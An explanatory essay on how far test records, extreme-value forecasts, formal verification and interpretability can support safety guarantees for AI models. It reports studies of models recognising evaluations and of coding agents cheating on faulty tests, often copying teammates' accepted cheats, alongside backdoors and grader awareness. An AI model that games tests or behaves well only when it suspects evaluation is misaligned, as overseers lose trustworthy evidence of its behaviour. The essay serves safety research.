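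(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A million clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. At that upper limit, the model would fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. Developers would need a billion clean tests to lower that number to 3.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same mix of situations as actual use. A million tests that consist of a thousand rewordings of each of a thousand questions may provide little more evidence than a thousand tests, which would raise the limit to 3 in a thousand. If one user in 10,000 tries to misuse the model but no tester does, the record puts no limit on how often the model fails with those users.

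Asking each question once also misses failures, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74.0 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6 percent rate in the first test but 63.9 percent in the second, so testing each request once would have missed this difference between the two models.

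### Forecasting failures worse than any observed

Engineers have a similar problem when they use a few decades of measurements to estimate the wind speed expected about once in 700 years. The mathematics they use, extreme value theory, can also be applied to language models if testers record how close each test came to failure, not only whether it failed.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic measured the probability that a query produces a particular harmful answer, which is above zero even for queries that the model almost always refuses. If we write this probability as e^(−L), a smaller L means a more dangerous query. Extreme value theory allows three shapes for the extremes of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one in which the most dangerous query's L shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows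 tenfold. They estimate that factor by fitting a straight line, on a suitable logarithmic scale, to the ten most dangerous queries in the test, and then extend the line.

In this invented example, L shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase:

| How rare the query is | L | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.0 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
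| 1 in 100,000 | 3.0 | 5.0% |

A test of 1,000 queries covers only the top two rows. A developer who has never seen a query work more than about once in 800 tries could still foresee that 100,000 queries will probably include one that works once in 20 tries.

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was about 50-fold, so some misses must have been very large. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

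These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but checking would take too many queries. They also assume that the test queries resemble the later ones.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts labelled toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights.

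They trace such errors to chance, to tails that don't follow a straight line, and to rare kinds of input that are missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts has a 1 percent chance of containing such a prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. A line fitted to a test set without one describes only ordinary prompts, even if it fits them perfectly.

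Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its worst scores lie close to the line. The training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts and by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret. A model may learn to lower its scores without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training.

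The shape of a tail is also hard to estimate from limited data. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of a small model's answers and estimated the tail index, which is higher when extreme values are more common. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard statistical test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

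### Scaling laws and the break of 2026

Developers also keep records across models and use them to forecast how models they haven't built yet will perform. The best-known regularities concern pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

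In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a model's loss falls as a power of the computation used to train it, a relationship called a scaling law. Their exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Starting from a loss of 2.00, three successive tenfold increases give 1.78, 1.59 and 1.42. Such a law can be fitted without knowing what any part of a network does. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used one to predict GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

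Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less than the one before, in this example by 0.22, then 0.19, then 0.17. If developers multiply their computation by the same factor every year, the law implies that loss will fall by less each year.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, by contrast, began to fall faster in 2026. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then fitted a trend to 13 of the models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At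 the new rate, which is about seven times as fast, nine months bring an improvement that would previously have taken more than five years. A forecast that extended the trend of 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated the models of late 2026, and one that assumed the usual slowdown would have underestimated them even more.

The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the scaling law may still hold, because it relates loss to computation, not time. The old trend would then have reflected a stalled effort, which nobody could have learned from the losses alone.

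Even a correct forecast of a model's loss would not settle what the model can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), presenting Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, likewise notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning.

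Different measures of progress have also changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes capability measures rising faster from about the time reasoning models appeared, though one of its four measures showed no change. OpenAI's loss kept falling slowly through that period. In 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but two capability indices stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

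Loss is even less informative about rare harm because it averages over every token. A model that starts giving one dangerous answer in a million will have almost the same loss as before.

### Tests that models recognise

A model can also have a clean record because it knows when someone is testing it. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a test as more likely to be a test than a real conversation was 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people scored 92. In November 2026, METR's *Notes* reported on a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. But Claude Opus 4.8 seemed aware of a grader in only about 5 percent of training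 episodes.

Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it passes a million tests without a failure, only 200,000 of them count as evidence about real use. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 to 15 in a million, or up to 15,000 failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises every test, the record sets no limit on the failure rate in real use. Testers can't make this correction without knowing how often the model recognises tests, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

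One remedy is to build tests out of real use. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply, and has the new model write another. Counting the bad replies gives a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a trial with GPT-5.4 in which the researchers made their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. According to a summary of the study, a baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was correct 54 percent of the time. Unlike in traditional tests, the models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real ones.

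The direction of a change is much easier to predict than its size. A sample of ordinary traffic is still subject to the 3/n limit. Agents are the hardest case because their behaviour depends on files, network services and the results of their earlier actions. Researchers have to simulate all of these to replay an agent's session, and a poor simulation may again look like a test to the model.

### Agents that behave well only alone

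Testers usually examine one agent at a time, but developers increasingly deploy agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well in teams. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

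In Vaid's experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Someone relying on the record of agents working alone would expect about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat, but the expected number is 15 if all of them have seen an accepted cheat.

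Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat copied it. The cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of that difference disappeared.

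Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Failures that spread this way are not independent, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them. Developers could run a million tests of single agents without seeing a failure and still learn little about a network in which one failure sets off many others.

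The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna accounted for about 16,000 of the 20,000 agents. In a later experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent in gpt-5.6-terra and from 9 to 86 percent in gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. By the 3/n rule, its true cheating rate in such cases could still be as high as about 3.6 percent. For *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times, and no run copied the cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so even the ranking of models may differ between settings.

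### What knowledge of mechanism could add

Knowing something about a model's internals can make each test more informative. Angell and colleagues used an internal direction associated with harmful answers to make a version of the model that gives such answers more often. They then sampled from this version and corrected for the difference. Suppose a harmful answer is a thousand times more probable in the altered version than in the original. Each harmful answer sampled counts as a thousandth of one. If 50 of 500 samples are harmful, the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. On their benchmarks, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. ARC hopes to calculate such rates from the weights. Angell and colleagues' method estimates the risk of a request that testers already have, but doesn't find requests they have missed.

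For extreme-value forecasts, the most useful discovery would be a rare kind of input that the model handles differently from the rest. Researchers found an input of this kind by studying attention heads, and predicted that "@@" would make Claude misjudge the length of a line. Testers can then add examples of such an input to the test set before fitting the forecast. An explanation that covered only the common inputs would not make the forecast more accurate.

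Studying the parts of a finished model would probably have helped least with the break in OpenAI's losses. If gw is right, the break came from research methods and computing power, which forecasters could have learned about only from the company. Interpretability might instead help with what loss doesn't measure, such as whether a model has learned to track what its grader wants.

When a model recognises tests, researchers can try to suppress its internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with the grader in Claude Fable 5. If the model then behaved differently, that would show that its clean record depended on recognising the test. Unchanged behaviour would be weaker evidence that the record didn't depend on recognition, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong direction or only part of the representation.

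Vaid looked for the cause of the copying in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a probe trained to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone scores 0 and being told that cheating is allowed scores 1, seeing a teammate's accepted cheat scored 0.49, and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, but the result suggests that the model treats a teammate's cheat as partial permission. This fits another of Vaid's results with gpt-5.6-luna, in which no teammate had cheated. When agents were told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. If permission is the cause, developers should expect cheating wherever something in an agent's surroundings looks like approval, even in settings with no record of cheating.

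## What safety guarantees remain possible?

A clean test record puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but only under conditions like those of the tests. In the strict sense, a safety guarantee is a claim that harmful behaviour is impossible or rarer than a stated rate, with its assumptions spelled out. Developers can also give weaker assurances, some of which require no knowledge of how the model works.

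### Five promises about a waterworks

Suppose a neural network at a waterworks reads the sensors and sets the chlorine dose, and any dose above 4 milligrams per litre is harmful. The strongest promise its engineers could make is that the network will never exceed this limit, whatever the sensors read. They could make a weaker promise, that it will exceed the limit less than once in a million readings, or that it won't exceed it as long as the flow meter is accurate. They could also fit a pump too small to deliver a harmful dose and promise nothing about the network. Or they could document their tests, safeguards and remaining doubts, and argue that the risk is acceptable.

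| Guarantee | What people must know | Does irreducibility rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is impossible on all inputs | The weights, the range of possible inputs and an exact definition of harm | No, but a proof may take too long to find |
| Harm is rarer than a stated rate | How often each kind of input occurs, and either many test results or the weights | No, because sampling needs no shortcut |
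| Harm is prevented if a named condition holds | How the safeguard works, and whether the condition holds | No, if people can check the safeguard separately from the model |
| Harm is limited by what the system can affect | Everything the system can reach, but nothing about its internals | No, because nobody has to predict the model |
| A reasoned case judges the risk acceptable | The evidence for each step of the argument, and where it is missing | No, but it makes long-run behaviour harder to argue about |

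The first promise in the table covers most of the model's behaviour, but it isn't always the one that protects people best. A small chlorine pump may protect a town better than a proof that rests on a false assumption. Like a building designed for a 700-year wind, the pump limits the danger without anyone having to predict when an emergency will happen. But its limit has to be safe in all the conditions where it will be used. If the pump can add at most 400 milligrams of chlorine a second to water flowing at 100 litres a second, the dose can't exceed 4 milligrams per litre. If the flow of water halves, the same pump can deliver 8 milligrams per litre.

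### Wolfram's unexpected consequences

Wolfram doubts that any set of rules will be enough to keep AI systems under control. *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* excerpts an interview in which Joe Walker asked him whether irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) impossible. Wolfram agreed that no such definition exists, but mainly because people and cultures disagree about what to aspire to. He then argued from irreducibility that nobody who writes constraints for AI systems can foresee everything that will result, so "there will always be an unexpected consequence".

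He is probably right, but a system can keep surprising people and still never do one particular thing. For example, there is no known shortcut for predicting Rule 30's pattern, but it is easy to calculate how far the pattern will have spread after a million steps. Engineers could prove that the chlorine dose never exceeds 4 milligrams even if they can't predict the exact dose each day.

Wolfram's argument works better against the claim that a list of prohibitions is complete. If the engineers forgot to set a minimum dose, their proof that the network can't overdose the water won't stop it from leaving bacteria there.

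Wolfram's own example shows how a simple prohibition can make an AI less useful. He was about to let ChatGPT run code on his computer when he realized that the code might log into his accounts and send emails. He could have forbidden the code to change any files, but then it couldn't have done much of what he wanted. An operating system can enforce that rule without anyone predicting what the code will do, so irreducibility doesn't rule out this kind of guarantee. Wolfram suggests writing a couple of hundred principles from which people could choose. One reader objected that he had just condemned frameworks of this kind.

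### Rice's theorem

Other writers argue from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, explains the argument with a short program. The program runs another program, A, and then does something unsafe, so it does the unsafe thing only if A stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell us whether any program A stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

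CSER replies that engineers only need to check particular programs, not every possible one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

A neural network is an easier case than an arbitrary program because each forward pass stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that trying every input would, in principle, settle any question about the network's outputs. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply, but there are usually far too many inputs to try.

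Melo and colleagues also recommend building systems whose safety is easy to prove. A judge program could check every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The whole system would then always satisfy the judge, whatever the network did. At the waterworks, it would be enough to add one line of code that replaces any dose above 4 with 4, even if the network had a billion weights. For a chatbot, the difficulty is writing a judge that recognises harm.

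The theorem becomes relevant again when a model runs in a loop, because an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs, and CSER replies that engineers could build one that doesn't. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* accepts that people can build reliable calculators despite these theorems, but argues that AI developers would have to show that their system won't run arbitrary programs. It adds that a system with that restriction might not be generally intelligent. This is a fair challenge, since coding agents already write and run their own programs, but developers can still limit how long those programs run and what they can access.

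*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes the argument even for arbitrary machines. Fox argues that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, so deciding this may be logically possible.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to strengthen the argument by considering AI systems that rewrite themselves. The paper grants that an algorithm can in principle check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. But it argues that no algorithm can tell, for every system that is safe now, whether its next change to itself will keep it safe.

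This is again a result about all possible systems. Developers could let a system install only changes with a machine-checked proof of safety. They would reject many safe changes along with the unsafe ones, but they would never have to decide the cases that no algorithm can. Gumbau Mezquita calls such schemes sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. That is accurate, but it is a much weaker claim than saying nobody can guarantee anything.

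### Proving something about every input

The main obstacle to proving things about networks is the amount of computation required. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run a model may have to try every input. If the verifier can also read the weights, it may be able to cover infinitely many inputs at once. The simplest way is to calculate upper and lower bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

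*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) illustrates this with two neurons. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. One neuron computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, the other computes y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. The example leaves out the ReLU, which would raise any negative end of an interval to zero. Suppose we want to prove that z never exceeds 3.5.

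Both y₁ and y₂ must lie between −2 and 2, so z must lie between −4 and 4. This bound holds for every input but is too loose to prove the claim. In fact, x₂ cancels out, leaving z = 2x₁, so z always lies between −2 and 2. The interval method misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated. They can't both equal 2, because x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

One remedy is to carry the formulas forward along with the intervals, which reveals at once that x₂ cancels. Another is to split the problem into cases:

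| Range of x₂ | y₁ = x₁ + x₂ | y₂ = x₁ − x₂ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −3 to 3 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | −2 to 1 | −3 to 3 |

The last two rows together cover every input, and z is at most 3 in both, which proves the claim. But the number of cases grows quickly. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, and halving each one's range would give 2^3072 cases. Practical verifiers choose their splits carefully, often according to whether a particular ReLU outputs zero. Even so, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so few researchers expect a method that is fast on all of them.

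Interval bounds also get much looser as networks get deeper. In one experiment, Vorobyov and Ilyushin saved memory by replacing tighter bounds with intervals in parts of the calculation. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, this shifted the final bounds by up to about 6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. The looser bounds were still correct, but a proof that the chlorine dose stays below 800 milligrams would not show that the dose is safe.

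### How large a network people can verify

Researchers compare their verifiers at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the networks used. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and its verification tasks range from changes to a single pixel to slight changes to all 150,528 input values. A language model with 100 billion weights is about 700 times as large. The competition's vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 weights. Their designers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

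*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, put the practical limit for proving that a model has no backdoors at roughly 10 million weights. Above that, verifiers ran out of time or produced bounds too loose to be useful. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for an image classifier with about 3.8 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a method for proving that a finding about one input also holds for all inputs close to it. On BERT-tiny, a very small language model, the method certified the output for at least 90 percent of 30 samples. The paper's experiments also include GPT-2, which has 124 million weights.

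Most of these proofs, like Hadad and colleagues' proofs about circuits, cover only small changes to particular inputs. Researchers can cover wider ranges when a network has few input variables. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have only five input variables and about 13,000 weights.

A correct proof about a network's mathematics may also fail to hold on the computer that runs it. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which may push an output very close to the limit past it. The compiler, which translates the network into instructions for a chip, could be malicious and add a backdoor after someone has proved the original network safe. Verifiers also have bugs. When scoring them, Ladner and colleagues deducted 150 points for each wrong verdict and gave 10 for each right one. They also included tasks with hidden counterexamples to catch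 verifiers that accept false claims.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Interpretability could reduce the computation needed for proofs, since someone who knows how a network works may have fewer cases to check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers, each of which had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models got 99.92 percent of all 16.8 million possible sequences right.

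Gross and colleagues first worked out the mechanism. A model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. If the input is 12, 40, 7, 25, nearly all its attention goes to the 40. The hard cases are inputs where other numbers are close to the largest, such as three 39s and one 40.

Gross and colleagues then wrote programs that read a model's weights and calculate an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. One of these programs checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. In place of 12, 40, 7, 25, it checks simpler sequences made of the same numbers, with 40 as the largest and 25 at the end, such as 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. They proved that if a model of this design gets all the simpler sequences right, it must also get the original right.

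| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism to group these sequences | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify a minor part of the model, with a careful limit on the error | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

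The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can shorten a proof. Guarantees also tended to be tighter when the simplified description fit the model better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful one should give a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

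But even a guarantee of at least 95.3 percent accuracy is weak for safety. It means an error rate of at most 4.7 percent, while the true rate is about 0.08 percent, nearly 60 times lower. If the errors were dangerous, nobody could approve the model based on that guarantee.

The last two rows of the table show that much of the difficulty comes from the small errors left by a simple description of a network. These errors follow no known pattern, and Gross and colleagues call them structureless. Suppose a description leaves out 100 small terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If the terms are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is usually between −1 and 1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, such as every term being 0.1, which gives a sum of 10. Over several layers, these allowances can multiply until the guarantee is worthless.

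Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors cancel often has no short explanation. They suggest settling for estimates that assume errors behave typically, an idea close to ARC's matching sampling principle. Such an estimate could be far closer to the truth, but it would not be a proof. The models they studied also had only one layer and lacked the blocks of ordinary neurons that large language models have.

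Other researchers try to guarantee a limit on the failure rate without first explaining the weights. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops methods for rare events in language models that aim to give guaranteed limits on the probability of an unsafe output. Like the 3/n limit from clean tests, such a limit gives little information about requests unlike those used to calculate it.

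### Guaranteed safe AI

All these proofs concern a network's outputs, but people also care about what those outputs do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees that cover both. It argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence, noting that testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

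Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. At the waterworks, the world model would describe how chlorine mixes and decays in the pipes, and the specification might be that no tap delivers water with more than 4 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The verifier could prove that the water never exceeds this level, or that the probability of exceeding it is below some limit. If neither proof is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate that becomes reliable as the computation continues.

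Critics have focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers then have to convince people that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Another critic, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, pointed to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee against bugs in its software, but no proof that it would land safely.

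The reply to these critics is that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side. To prove that no tap gets too much chlorine, engineers could assume that none of it decays in the pipes. Some does decay, so the real water will contain no more chlorine than the model predicts. To prove that every tap gets enough, they would assume the fastest physically possible decay. They can also install a monitor that compares measurements with the model and switches to a simpler, safer controller if the two disagree.

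A backup controller makes the proof easier too. The engineers only have to show that, after the network's next decision or two, the backup could still bring the water to a safe state. They don't have to prove that every decision is good. This works even if nobody can predict the network far ahead, because the system repeats the check as it runs, but it requires that the backup and the monitor work.

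Erring on the safe side is much harder when an AI system mainly affects people, for example by giving a stranger advice. A cautious model of the stranger would have to allow almost any reaction, so the verifier would reject almost everything the AI could write.

### From proving AI safe to proving what it makes

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. The agency had planned to pay a team to train specialised AI systems for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it dropped this plan because general-purpose models had improved so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. The programme turned instead to tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a provably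 secure firewall for power grids and water systems, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

The next director, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The agency moved £18 million from training AI systems to the tools. The original hope was to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

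Much of the work therefore concerns what AI systems produce, such as software, rather than the systems themselves. This avoids the problem of irreducibility, because a small, trusted program can check a proof even if nobody understands the AI that wrote it. People still have to examine the specification and its assumptions, since a firewall can meet its specification and still let through an attack that the specification doesn't cover.

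Some proofs of this kind hold for all future time without calculating what happens at each step. If every step a controller takes lowers a ball's energy, the ball can never climb above a certain height, however irregular its path. A quantity that steadily falls like this is called a Lyapunov function. Lyapunov functions may be hard to find but much easier to check, so Ammann wants AI systems to search for them. The scale is still small, and one task in the verification competition requires such a proof for a simplified drone with a 275-weight network.

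### Looking inside a model before release

Nobody has proved that a leading language model is safe, so its developers have to argue from incomplete evidence. Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to include numbers, such as how many accidents of a given size to expect each year. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

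Their simple example is a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is too generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of such a record, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles. They add that even a sound figure could become outdated if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars.

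Interpretability can add a different kind of evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this to a medical scan that would check a model for faults such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He strongly expected such a scan to exist within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI might arrive first. Anthropic had by then found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case those features would be at most 3 percent of the total.

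Even if Anthropic reaches the goal, a clean scan won't prove that a model is safe. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and a scan finds 90 percent of these problems and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a problem and the scan misses 10 of them. It passes 910 models, so about 1.1 percent of those that pass have a serious problem, compared with 10 percent before the scan. That would be a large improvement, but only if the 90 percent figure is right.

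The share of a real model's problems that researchers find is hard to establish because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can plant problems and count how many their colleagues find, as Anthropic did with a hidden objective, but a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

Anthropic's more recent findings, such as the signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, concern particular problems and don't measure what share of all problems such methods catch, so they can't show how close Anthropic is to its goal. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

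Developers report a new model's tests and risks in a system card, and evidence from inside the model can change how much weight those test results deserve. If a model passes a million tests and a probe flags 5 percent as ones the model recognised as tests, leaving those out barely changes the upper limit on its failure rate, which is about 3 in a million. But if the probe detects only one in ten of the tests the model recognised, the model recognised half of the million, and leaving those out doubles the limit to about 6 in a million.
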